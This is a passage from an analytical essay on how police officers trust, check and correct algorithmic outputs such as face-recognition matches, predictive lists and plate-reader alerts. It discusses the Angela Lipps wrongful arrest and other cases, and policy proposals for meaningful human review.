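These interviews are good evidence that officers can understand a model's weaknesses without seeing its code, but weaker evidence of what officers do, because people may describe themselves as more independent than they are on a busy shift. Senior officers also helped recruit the participants, and Sandhu and Fussey do not claim that the findings apply to police in general.

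Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin's *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021) draws on fieldwork in a large American urban police department and a midsized criminal court. In both places, staff resisted predictive tools by dragging their feet and by obscuring the data the tools relied on. They feared that the software would devalue their skills and that managers would use it to watch them. Brayne and Christin conclude that the tools moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisation rather than removing it.

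Resistance of this kind does not correct errors. An officer who ignores every forecast ignores the good ones along with the bad, and leaves no record of which were which. Token use may be worse for the department than open refusal. An officer who parked in a PredPol box to write up an earlier case would still have turned it green, as if she were following the forecast. A manager who later compared crime in the patrolled boxes with crime elsewhere would count her time there as a patrol.

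### Dutch officers and the escape route

The most direct experiment on police gives some support to both sides. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) recruited 124 Dutch police officers with experience of street work. Each officer received up to three invented scenarios in an online survey: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each scenario, the officer chose between two locations from which to help cut off the suspects' escape. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the locations.

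Earlier interviews had shown which location most officers would favour. Officers said, for instance, that cash machine robbers almost always escape by motorway in fast cars, so they would favour a position near the motorway over the alternative. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation matched the officers' judgement and whether it came with a short explanation. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

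| Average trust (1 to 7) | No explanation | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice conflicted with police judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matched police judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice more when it matched their own judgement, by about 0.4 points after statistical adjustment. Explanations made no significant difference. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers don't follow AI blindly and are more prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe.

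The result is plausible, but the effects are smaller than the conclusion implies. Officers rated even conflicting advice well above 4, the middle of the scale, so they did not reject it outright. Trust also had a modest link to action. One extra point of trust raised the odds of following the advice by about 28%, an estimate that only just reached statistical significance. A gap of 0.4 points would therefore raise the odds by about 10% through trust alone.

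The groups also differed in their general trust in technology. Among officers who received no explanation, those with matching advice reported a little under 0.6 points more trust than those with conflicting advice. Selten and colleagues consider this gap too small to matter and suggest that the advice itself may have caused it. But it is about as large as the difference in trust that the study set out to measure, and it is between the same two groups where that difference was greatest.

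The bigger limitation is that the experiment can't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. It included a group that received no recommendation, but the analysis left this group out because it did not test the study's hypotheses. Comparing the other officers' choices with that group's would show how many went to an unexpected location because the software recommended it. The study also measured whether advice matched police judgement, not whether it was correct. Officers who distrust advice that conflicts with their own judgement will reject some bad recommendations and some good ones, and the experiment does not show which they would reject more often.

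Selten and colleagues add that automation bias mainly occurs in fields where people have long used highly reliable systems. The Dutch officers in the survey had no such history with the mock system they were shown. They might be less sceptical after a year of using a system that was usually right, which is also when a rare mistake would be hardest to notice.

The finding about explanations casts doubt on the hope that clearer software will solve the problem, but the explanations in the experiment were single sentences, such as a remark that robbers often flee by motorway. They gave officers a reason for the advice but nothing they could check. A later paper by Bruijnes and two of the same researchers, *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (2025), argues that an explanation should ideally help a user decide whether to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation.

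### When the software agrees with a suspicion

An officer who trusts only the outputs that match her own view will catch some mistakes that an officer who trusts everything would miss, but she will still accept the mistakes that look right to her. For example, if software wrongly flags 100 people and she already suspected 50 of them, she will accept those 50 flags and reject the rest.

| | Wrong flags | Rejected by the officer | Wrong flags that remain |
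| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People she already suspected | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| People she did not suspect | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 55 |

Her review removes almost half of the wrong flags, but it raises the share of them that fall on people she already suspected from 50% to 82%. If her suspicions follow a prejudice, the final list will reflect that prejudice more strongly than the software's list did, even though she rejected many of its flags.

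Agreement can also make her too confident. Suppose a man's arrest record leads her to think there is a 20% chance that he was involved in a robbery. An independent witness then identifies him, and the witness is four times as likely to do so if he is guilty as if he is innocent. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so she should think the chance is 50%.

If software flags him instead, only because of the same arrest record, she should stay at 20%, because raising her estimate as she would for the witness would count the arrests twice. Independent corroboration must be reliable regardless of the software's output, and ideally it should also come from a different source than the original suspicion.

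The mistake is easy to make because a score looks more scientific than a suspicion. An officer might hesitate to tell a supervisor that she has a feeling about someone, but not that the system gave him a high score. If the score is based on arrests that officers made because of similar feelings, the supervisor is hearing those officers' suspicions in a more respectable form. The British detective inspector who already knew the names on her list was right to find the software unhelpful. Another officer could have taken the same list as proof that her own instincts were good.

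Selective trust also limits the benefit of a better model. If developers removed a bias from the software, its recommendations would more often conflict with the views of officers who still held that bias. Selten and colleagues warn that these officers may then reject the fairer recommendations. A force that introduces software to restrain its officers' prejudices therefore can't rely on those officers alone to judge when the software is right.

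### When deference is the rule

The officers discussed so far defer out of habit, though they are free to question an output. Rules can also require officers to defer, so an officer who spots a mistake may not be allowed to act on what she knows. Training might help with habitual deference, but ending required deference means changing the rule.

Police organisations differ in how much they defer to algorithms, even when they use similar software. Selten and colleagues cite a study by Albert Meijer and others that compared predictive policing in the Netherlands and Germany. Dutch officers treated the system as a "helping hand", while German officers found it harder to depart from the recommendations. The VioGén rule lies somewhere in between, since an officer can raise a risk level that is too low but can lower one that is too high only if she finds a mistake in the form.

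A much stronger rule may apply to Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that US immigration officers use on their phones. An officer photographs someone in the street, and the app searches government photographs and returns a name and information about immigration status. In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the most senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officials had told the committee the agency treats an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By his account, an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is a foreigner.

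This is a critic's account of what officials said rather than the text of a policy, and "may ignore" is weaker than "must ignore". The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has defended Mobile Fortify as a lawful tool that uses a deliberately high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration data. A high threshold reduces false matches, but it doesn't settle what an officer should do when a match conflicts with a birth certificate.

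404 Media reported in January 2026 that, according to an official's testimony, the app had returned two different names for one detained woman, both of them wrong. An officer who scanned her only once would have seen one name and no sign of a problem. A birth certificate can also be forged or borrowed, so an officer should not automatically believe it either. But when the certificate and the app disagree, a careful officer would treat that as a sign of error and check fingerprints or call the office that issued the certificate. If the rule is as Thompson described it, the officer can skip that check and still be following instructions.

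A written requirement to check an algorithm's output only helps if police follow it. Vagle reports that the maker of the face recognition software used in the Angela Lipps case said police must obtain independent corroboration, but police arrested her without discovering her alibi. The West Fargo police later acknowledged "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's AI tools. When one agency relies on another's tools, each can assume that the other has done the checking.

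## Why is a wrong output hard to undo once police have acted on it?

A wrong match is easiest to correct before anyone acts on it. Once a detective has sworn a statement and a judge has signed a warrant, other officials rely on those documents and may never learn how weak the evidence behind them was. Lungu and Johnson wrote in Salon that uncertainty disappears when police turn a statistical output into a decision. In the Angela Lipps case, it disappeared at several points, and someone could have caught the mistake at each one.

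### How Angela Lipps went to jail

Accounts differ on what the police in Fargo, North Dakota, and neighbouring West Fargo each did. Vagle attributes the admission of "a few errors" to West Fargo, but it came from Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief. Sottile's March 2026 CNN report, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, describes the division of work most clearly and includes statements from both departments. West Fargo ran the face search, after which Fargo investigated Lipps and sent the case to prosecutors. West Fargo never sought charges against her and said it lacked the evidence to charge anyone for the fraud in its own city.

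In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to withdraw money from banks in the area. West Fargo police ran the picture from one of the fake cards through Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs collected from the internet. The software returned a photograph of Lipps from social media as a possible match, according to a summary of Lipps's later complaint in Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. According to some reports, police searched with bank surveillance footage, but Zibolski later said that nobody had, as reported in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

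The difference matters because a thief can put anyone's photograph on a fake card, so even a perfect match would identify the woman in the picture, who might never have been near the bank. West Fargo police could have checked by also searching with the surveillance photographs.

Fargo's detectives asked West Fargo for help with their own cases and received the match. They wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched with the surveillance photographs too. They could have found out by asking West Fargo which pictures it had used. Fargo could also have sent the footage to the North Dakota State and Local Intelligence Center, where staff are trained in face recognition. Zibolski did so in March 2026, and the centre identified other potential suspects.

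A Fargo detective then compared the footage with Lipps's social media accounts and her Tennessee driving licence (Reason, *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma*, 2026). He reportedly wrote in court documents that she appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle (PPC Land, *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*).

The resemblance the detective saw adds little to the evidence from the software's match. A thief who borrows a photograph for a fake card will probably choose one that looks like her, and the software then finds faces that look like the photograph, so the detective could expect some resemblance even if Lipps was innocent. He may also have overestimated the resemblance, since volunteers in the experiment by Howard and colleagues rated faces as more alike after seeing a "same person" label.

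He could instead have looked for any sign that she had travelled to North Dakota. Her lawyers say officers knew she lived in Tennessee. They also say they have seen no evidence that anyone investigated where she was at the time. Nobody from the Fargo police contacted her before her arrest.

The Cass County prosecutors applied for a warrant, and a judge signed it on 1 July 2025. Either could have asked how the police got Lipps's name. Lipps alleges that the detective, Lucas Heck, presented her to them as positively identified and left out that the match was only a lead. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city and Heck deny this in their answer to her lawsuit and say that investigators used other methods alongside face recognition.

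Once there was a warrant, the US marshals who arrested Lipps on 14 July had to check only whether she was the Angela Lipps it named, and she was. A court handling an extradition also generally checks the prisoner's identity and the paperwork, and leaves the question of guilt to the state that requested it. Officials can do these checks perfectly and still not discover that the police have the wrong suspect.

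Lipps spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail, though the match may not explain all of that time. Gulf News notes that court records link part of it to probation violations over earlier, unrelated conduct, while FindLaw attributes the delay to her contesting extradition. Her lawyers have seen an email telling North Dakota officials about the arrest on the day it happened. But even after she reached Fargo, Zibolski said, the county had no easy way to tell his detectives that someone was in custody on their warrant. The detectives could have found out by reading the jail's daily list of new prisoners.

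A defence lawyer eventually found the mistake. He asked Lipps for her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. Prosecutors told the detective about the new evidence on 12 December. On 23 December the detective, the prosecutor and the judge agreed to dismiss the charges. Lipps left jail the next day, 12 days after the detective learned of the evidence. She had been in custody for 163 days.

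Her release did not undo the loss of her home, her car and her dog. The court dismissed the charges "without prejudice", which means prosecutors can bring them again. When Zibolski was asked in March 2026 whether he would apologise to her, he said the police still did not know who was involved in the fraud. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that her lawyer, Dane DeKrey, asked for a specific admission that she had no part in the fraud and had not received one by September, when she sued the city and Heck.

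### What Fargo learned, and when

Eight months after the arrest, Fargo's police did not know which tool had produced the match. KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy* reports that the department first said its detectives had used the state intelligence centre. Zibolski learned on 19 March 2026 that the match had come from West Fargo's system. He said the department's leaders had not known about that system and would not have allowed detectives to use it.

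Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that West Fargo says it had received "numerous requests" from Fargo for such searches. This worries me more than the single wrong match. If detectives often used a system their leaders did not know about, other cases may rest on searches with the wrong picture, and the department would have had trouble finding them.

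*Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), a policy the Fargo Police Department issued on 25 March, deals with much of this. Officers may no longer use another police force's system. They should submit every suitable image of an incident and must record each search, its results and the agency that ran it in their reports, including any arrest report. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, the investigator and a supervisor must review whether independent evidence supports the match.

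The policy also bans arrests based "solely" on a match. That ban might not have protected Lipps, because the detective could have cited his own comparison of the photographs. The requirement for independent evidence is stronger, if supervisors understand that a second look at the same face isn't independent evidence.

A similar rule had already failed in Florence, Kentucky, where police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, although he was not at the bank when someone presented it. His complaint says the department's own policy treated face recognition only as a source of leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his suit against the detective go ahead in November 2026.

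### How many people have police wrongly arrested?

Nobody knows how many people police have wrongly arrested after a face match, because the published counts include only cases that became public. *Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation from January 2025, found at least eight Americans arrested this way. It also found 15 departments in 12 states that had arrested people named by the software without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of those people may have been guilty, but requiring such evidence before an arrest would have protected the others.

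Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in April 2026, lists 14 cases dating back to 2019. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the count at 15 in June. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project put it at 16 or more in September, according to a Fox News report cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The Federation of American Scientists' March figure of at least nine was already well out of date.

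Even the higher counts are incomplete. Prosecutors dropped Osorio's charges in 2025, but the ACLU's April list doesn't include him, and the states it named in June don't include Kentucky. Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth person on the list, went to jail in 2021, and the ACLU publicised her case almost five years later. The counts would also miss anyone who pleaded guilty to get out of jail or never learned about the search.

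The counts also can't be used to calculate an error rate, since nobody has published how many searches American police run or how many arrests follow. Sixteen cases could come from a rare failure in a heavily used tool, or from a common failure that is seldom discovered.

These cases are more useful for showing how investigations went wrong. Officers could have caught many of the mistakes without knowing anything about software. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, though the suspect in the footage was not pregnant. In New York, Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted. In Nijeer Parks's case in New Jersey, officers did not wait for fingerprint and DNA results that would have pointed to someone else.

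In at least seven cases, police went straight from a face match to a photo line-up. The witness saw one person the software had chosen for looking like the suspect, alongside others it had not chosen, and picked the lookalike. Police then appeared to have two pieces of evidence, but the witness's identification was largely a result of the face match.

### Drivers who never learn why police stopped them

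A person can dispute an algorithm's output only if they know about it. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the US Border Patrol was using license plate readers across the country and an algorithm that flagged vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents could then ask local police to stop the driver. The officer would give an ordinary reason for the stop, such as speeding or an air freshener that blocked the view, and question the driver without mentioning the alert.

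Alek Schott, a Texan, went through such a stop in 2022 after an overnight business trip. A sheriff's deputy said he had drifted over a lane marking, and officers searched his truck for more than an hour without finding anything illegal. Schott sued, and learned only through the lawsuit that federal agents had been watching his journey. The Associated Press also reported that the Border Patrol had tried to keep the plate readers out of police reports and court papers, and had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details.

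Such secrecy makes it hard for either the driver or the people who run the algorithm to correct an error. The driver can argue about the lane marking, but that doesn't challenge the alert. American courts generally accept a stop if the driver broke a traffic rule, whatever else prompted it, so they may never examine the alert. When a search finds nothing, the people who run the algorithm learn that it was wrong only if someone records the result and sends it to them.

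Route alerts may spread beyond the border. Jay Stanley of the ACLU warned in 2025 that Flock, a company that sells license plate readers to local police, had begun to offer automatic alerts about suspicious patterns of movement. A driver with an innocent reason for an odd route can easily explain it, but only if someone asks.

Police have long been able to use a traffic stop to hide the fact that a case began with an informant's tip. An algorithm lets them do this on a much larger scale because it can examine every car that passes a camera.

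### Lists with no way off

People who learn about an output may have no way to appeal against it, as happened with Chicago's Strategic Subject List. In 2013, a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, and warned him that he was on the list. *Heat Listed*, Matt Stroud's 2021 account for The Verge, reports that officers told him he was likely to be involved in a shooting but could not say whether he would be the shooter or the victim. McDaniel said that neighbours saw the police attention and took him for an informant, and he was later shot twice.

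If McDaniel is right about why he was shot, the police visit helped bring about what the model had predicted. Anyone who checked his score against police records would count the prediction as a success. His account alone can't establish the cause of the two shootings, but the Chicago police had no procedure for him to put it on the record.

Such a procedure mattered more because the list was supposed to direct help to people in danger but did not reliably help them. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), RAND's evaluation of the first version, followed 426 people on the list. They were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide than similar people who were not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. RAND thought this might be because officers had used the list to find suspects.

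From 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, scored residents partly on their arrests, including arrests without a conviction, and on reports that named them as suspects. Analysts then chose the people they considered most likely to offend again. The Tampa Bay Times reported in *Targeted* (2020) that deputies had repeatedly visited almost 1,000 people over five years, often without a warrant or evidence of a particular crime. They fined some families for overgrown grass or missing house numbers. One former deputy described the aim as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue."

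Four residents sued. In December 2024 the sheriff's office, which had already ended the programme, settled and paid $105,000. It admitted that it had violated the Constitution through the visits and by putting people on the list without first giving them notice or a chance to object. The Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, represented the plaintiffs for free, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary resident without free legal help could have got off the list.

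Pasco's list depended on analysts' choices as well as a formula, and a detective could have drawn up a similar list by hand. Gang databases cause much the same problems without predicting anything. But Pasco's score made it harder to argue with deputies at the door, because they could say that the system had picked the person.

### Why correcting a probability is hard

Many privacy laws let people correct false information about themselves. Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove argue in *The Prediction Society* that this right does not suit predictions, because it is designed for statements that are either true or false, and a claim about someone's future is neither when an official acts on it. They call this the unfalsifiability problem. If the prediction is a probability, the problem remains even after the outcome is known, because what one person does can't show that a 30% score was wrong.

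A right to correction helps only when a file contains an error. Suppose two men each have a score of 30% and three arrests on file. One of the first man's arrests was really his brother's, so he gets the record corrected and his score falls to 22%. The second man's arrests are all his own, but he has since moved to another city and taken a job on the night shift. His risk may have fallen further than the first man's, but he has nothing to correct because his file contains nothing false.

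Chicago's practice of counting arrests that ended in acquittal is an example of the same gap. The arrests did happen, and the mistake was the decision to include them in the model.

European regulators addressed this difficulty in their 2018 guidelines on profiling, which cover general data protection law, not the separate rules for police. They give the example of a patient whom a computer puts in the group most likely to get heart disease. Even if he never becomes ill, the label isn't necessarily inaccurate, because it means only that he is at higher risk. The regulators held that the right to correction covers scores as well as the data behind them, and suggested that the patient could add a statement with more detailed medical information. A man on a police list could do the same, but the statement would help him only if someone read it and had the power to change or disregard the score.

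He could also try to show that the model is badly calibrated, but he would need outcomes for hundreds of strangers, and he doesn't have access to those police records.

An officer's hunch is no easier to correct than an algorithm's score, because a person can't demand that a detective stop suspecting him. But a score stays in a database where other officers can find it years later, so a right to have it deleted or recalculated would matter more than a right to challenge a hunch.

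### When the evidence belongs to a company

A defendant may know that police used an output and still be unable to find out whether it was right. Michael Williams, a 65-year-old Chicagoan, spent almost a year in jail, charged with murdering a young man he had given a lift to in 2020. Williams said that someone in another car shot his passenger. Prosecutors accused him of firing the gun inside his own car, and their main evidence was silent security footage and a noise that ShotSpotter's microphones picked up. The Associated Press reported in 2021 that the company guarded the workings of its system as a trade secret. Prosecutors dropped the case in July 2021, saying they did not have enough evidence.

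Bank records could clear Lipps without anyone examining Clearview's software. Williams admitted he was at the scene, so he had no comparable alibi. It might have helped him to test how reliably the microphones can be used to distinguish a shot inside a car from one beside it, but he would have needed the company's data or cooperation to do so.

Secrecy does the most damage in cases like his, where the output is evidence about an event that nothing else recorded well. Lawyers face a similar problem when police refuse to name an informant. But they can usually cross-examine an eyewitness about how far away she stood, and she can't refuse to answer by claiming a trade secret.

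### One mistake in three counties

Agencies pass outputs on, and each time they may leave out more of the original doubt. In Kimberlee Williams's case, someone withdrew thousands of dollars from banks in Maryland in December 2019 and January 2020. An investigator for the bank sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, a national email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran the picture through face recognition software and replied with Williams's name and photograph.

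The investigator told police in the first county that the identification came from "facial recognition software", but not who had run the search or how. The investigator wrote to police in two other counties that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. Yu and Wessler say the police also kept the face search from the court when they applied for a warrant. By then, the result of an anonymous search was being described as a recognition, and the first county's suspicion of Williams had become a reason for the other two to suspect her.

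Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. Social media posts with location tags could have shown she was at home at the time. Security officers at a military base found the warrants when she and her daughter went there to deliver food, and she spent six months in jails in Oklahoma and two Maryland counties. Clearing her name in one county was not enough, because she could not go home until the last of the charges was dropped.

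Copies held outside the police can also remain after a record is corrected. Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, was arrested after a wrong match. His charges were dropped and his arrest record was wiped, but the ACLU says his police photograph was still online in June 2026. Websites that republish such photographs cause the same problem for people arrested because a witness was mistaken. A false match adds the danger that the arrest photograph could end up in a gallery police use for later searches.

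### Everyone did only part of it

Dillon's case also shows how responsibility gets divided among agencies. Police suspected a man of trying to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, over 300 miles from Dillon's home. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance pictures through a face recognition system that the Pinellas County sheriff's office operated. The Jacksonville Beach police then showed a witness Dillon's photograph in a line-up and got a warrant.

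One agency operated the system but did not choose the pictures, an employee of a second ran the search, and officers from a third sought the arrest. Dillon is suing all three.

In its answer to Lipps, Fargo emphasises that other agencies conducted the searches and says that any fault "belongs to Lipps or to other parties the city doesn't control". The city also acknowledges that it had no formal written policy on face recognition and gave its officers no in-house training in it. Clearview says that trained police officers must independently corroborate its results. FindLaw says that prosecutors asked for the warrant and a judge approved it. Zibolski told reporters that he had found no malicious or intentional conduct and that there might be no discipline, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026).

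Each of these statements could be true, but together they leave nobody responsible for finding out why the match was wrong and whether the same mistake had affected anyone else. Blame can also delay a correction, because a detective who expects to be sued has less reason to admit a mistake early, when an admission would have helped Lipps most.

Courts may simplify matters by holding the last officer in the chain responsible. In Osorio's case, the judge denied the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from many lawsuits, at this stage. The ruling gives detectives a reason to check matches themselves, but it puts little pressure on whoever supplies them.

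### Is a suspect's denial unfairly discounted?

The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "testimonial injustice" in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). It occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. One of her main examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which white jurors disbelieve a Black defendant despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth.

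A suspect's denial seems to do little to undo a match. Dillon told police that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, while an employee had described the perpetrator as a regular customer. Plate reader records showed no trace of Dillon's car near the restaurant around the time of the crime. The ACLU says police told the court none of this when they asked for the warrant.

A listener can doubt a suspect's denial without treating the suspect unjustly, because guilty people deny things too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of innocent suspects and 90% of guilty ones deny the crime. A detective who is 90% sure that a match is correct should still be about 89% sure after a denial.

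Suppose the suspect offers bank records of purchases in another state at the time of the crime, and an innocent person is 25 times as likely as a guilty one to have such records. If the records check out, the detective's confidence should fall from 90% to about 26%. Even someone who trusts the software far too much therefore has good reason to ask for them. The suspect in such a case is wronged because nobody checks a claim that could easily be checked.

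Fricker's definition also requires prejudice. A detective who would believe the software over anyone, regardless of race or class, makes the different mistake of giving the match too much credit. A candidate from a very large gallery may be more likely to be innocent than guilty. José Medina, another philosopher, has argued that credibility is comparative, so giving one speaker too much can wrong another. On his view, the detective may wrong the suspect without being prejudiced against him. I think this describes most of the known cases better, although Medina was writing about people, not software.

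Prejudice may still contribute. Most of the people in the known cases are Black, and an officer who suspects a man because of his race will more easily dismiss what he says. But some software also makes more errors on Black faces, which could produce the same pattern, so the list of cases can't show how much each contributes.

Lipps's case does not fit the basic definition of testimonial injustice, because nobody asked her anything before the arrest. Fricker uses the term "pre-emptive testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice keeps people from asking for someone's word at all. Whether it applies to Lipps depends on why nobody called her. Detectives often avoid warning a suspect before an arrest, which is a reasonable precaution if they have checked the suspect's whereabouts in other ways.

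Convincing detectives that the output is wrong may not be enough to free a suspect either. Detroit detectives questioned Robert Williams in 2020 about watches stolen from a shop. As Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that year, he held the picture of the thief beside his own face, and one detective said that the computer must have got it wrong. The detectives accepted his word, but he was already in custody on a warrant, and when he asked whether he could go, they told him he could not.

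### Which of these problems are new?

Better software would not make a wrong identification easier to undo. If a bank teller had mistakenly picked Lipps out of a book of photographs, Lipps would still have faced the same warrant, slow extradition and jail with no easy way to notify detectives. Prosecutors could still have kept the right to charge her again, and the city could still have refused to clear her name.

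Ordinary carelessness also causes many of the errors that people associate with machines. The Institute for Justice (2026) collected cases in which plate readers led police to the wrong people. Machines caused about a third of the mistakes, and in the rest officers had entered the wrong information or misread the system's output. San Diego police, for example, were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking and had no plate number. Flock's software, which can search by make, model and colour, found a red Alfa Romeo that had been five miles away during the attempt. The officers arrested all three people in it.

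The software had found a car of the right type, and the officers assumed it was the one they were looking for. Police made that mistake long before they used cameras to search. But a search of billions of photographs can also bring in someone with no connection to the place, the victim or the crime. Without such a search, a teller in Fargo would have had no reason to pick out a woman in Tennessee whom she had never seen. The person identified then has to prove, from a jail a thousand miles away, that she was at home.

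## What does a human reviewer need to overturn a wrong output?

Many governments let their agencies use an algorithm as long as a person checks its outputs. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that rely on such a check, and concludes that people usually can't provide it. Twenty of the documents restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having an official approve whatever the algorithm outputs. Another 14 leave the final decision to human discretion. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement but don't define it precisely.

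Green concludes from the evidence he reviews that discretion often makes decisions worse. In experiments, people ignored accurate recommendations and followed inaccurate ones, and when they overrode an algorithm they were usually wrong. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and some were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. London police, by contrast, trusted live face recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

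An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is part of why review is difficult. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this arrangement one of the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Green adds that judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one.

Green's second objection is that a human check makes a bad tool look safe and shifts blame for its errors to the people using it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the police chief said that face recognition had not failed and blamed the arrest on "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose the system were more responsible for the arrest than the detective.

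Green's evidence is strongest for predictions such as risk scores, where the reviewer often has much the same facts as the formula and combines them less consistently. It is weaker where the reviewer can find information the software lacked. A detective didn't need to be better than Clearview at comparing faces to discover that Angela Lipps was in Tennessee. Green cites an exception of this kind from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A technical fault had corrupted some of its risk scores, but the staff also had the caller's allegations and the family's records.

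### Green's alternative

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to publish a written case for an algorithm before adopting it for high-stakes decisions, and the public or an elected body would have to approve that case. He suggests that cities copy an ordinance from Cambridge, Massachusetts, which since 2018 has required departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology.

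The agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection, and that the decision doesn't depend too much on individual judgment. If a person is supposed to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need experimental evidence that people can do so. Green would start by testing members of the public, because such tests are quick and cheap, and then test the officials who would use the tool. After adopting it, the agency would keep monitoring how officials used it.

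Chicago's police could not have met this standard for their Strategic Subject List, because nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5 of the model. That is a good argument for the proposal, because an agency that must produce evidence before it buys a model can't simply promise that its officers will be careful.

But approval could give the same false comfort that Green attributes to human review. A council might rely on the vendor's figures, and a police chief could later cite the vote to defend the software. Experiments may also overstate how well reviewers perform, because an officer who knows that researchers are watching will probably check more carefully than she does at the end of a night shift. Even if a city chooses its software well, some outputs will be wrong, and somebody will still have to stop the police from acting on them.

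Green would also ban some tools, including police face recognition, no matter how accurate they are. That is a judgment about surveillance and justice, and a city could reject it and still accept his demand for evidence about reviewers.

### What real review requires

To judge a face match with a score of 0.9, a detective needs to know that the score doesn't mean a 90% chance of having the right man, and how often the software is wrong on images as poor as hers. She also needs the underlying evidence, which for a face match is the picture used in the search. Fargo's detectives had a name but not the picture, which they assumed came from the bank's cameras.

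*'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes an Oregon immigration officer's court testimony about ELITE, Palantir software that maps people the government might deport and scores its confidence in their addresses. The officer said that a raid had started from an ELITE lead, and that he didn't know what data the system's recommendations were based on. Without knowing the data, he could only accept or reject the recommendation as a whole, however careful he was.

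Some of the most useful evidence, such as an alibi or a suspect's height, is outside the system and takes time to collect. An analyst with 120 matches to check in an eight-hour shift has four minutes for each, which is enough to compare two photographs but not to obtain bank records. *The AI Trapdoor Lying in Wait for Workers* (Stanley, 2025) gives an example of how vendors make this shortage of time worse. Axon, which sells software to police forces, advertises "policy guidance in seconds" from a chatbot that searches a department's manual. But it also tells officers always to check the answer against the official policy, and checking takes up most of the time the product was supposed to save.

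A reviewer can learn from training which mistakes to expect, although Green notes that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. The reviewer also needs the power to stop any police action that follows from the output. If she can only add a comment to a file, an arrest may go ahead even when her objection is correct.

Finally, rejecting an output must not be harder for the reviewer than accepting it. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override. Green lists this requirement among the measures researchers should test. It could discourage careless overrides, but if the reviewer can accept an output with one click and has to write a page to reject it, she will accept some that she doubts. A police force could ask for a short reason in both cases.

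Officers can also be blamed more for cancelling a correct alert than for accepting a wrong one. If an officer cancels a gun alert and there is a gun, everyone will know who cancelled it. Attitudes within a force matter too. Laperruque quotes a Chicago police training slide on face recognition: "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." An officer trained that way might well keep quiet about a search that pointed to someone other than the suspect.

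### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Taki Allen's case shows that a review can reach the right answer and still not stop the police. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Allen, aged 16 according to later reports, was waiting for a lift with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He was holding a bag of crisps when Omnilert, a program the school system used to scan camera images for guns, flagged him.

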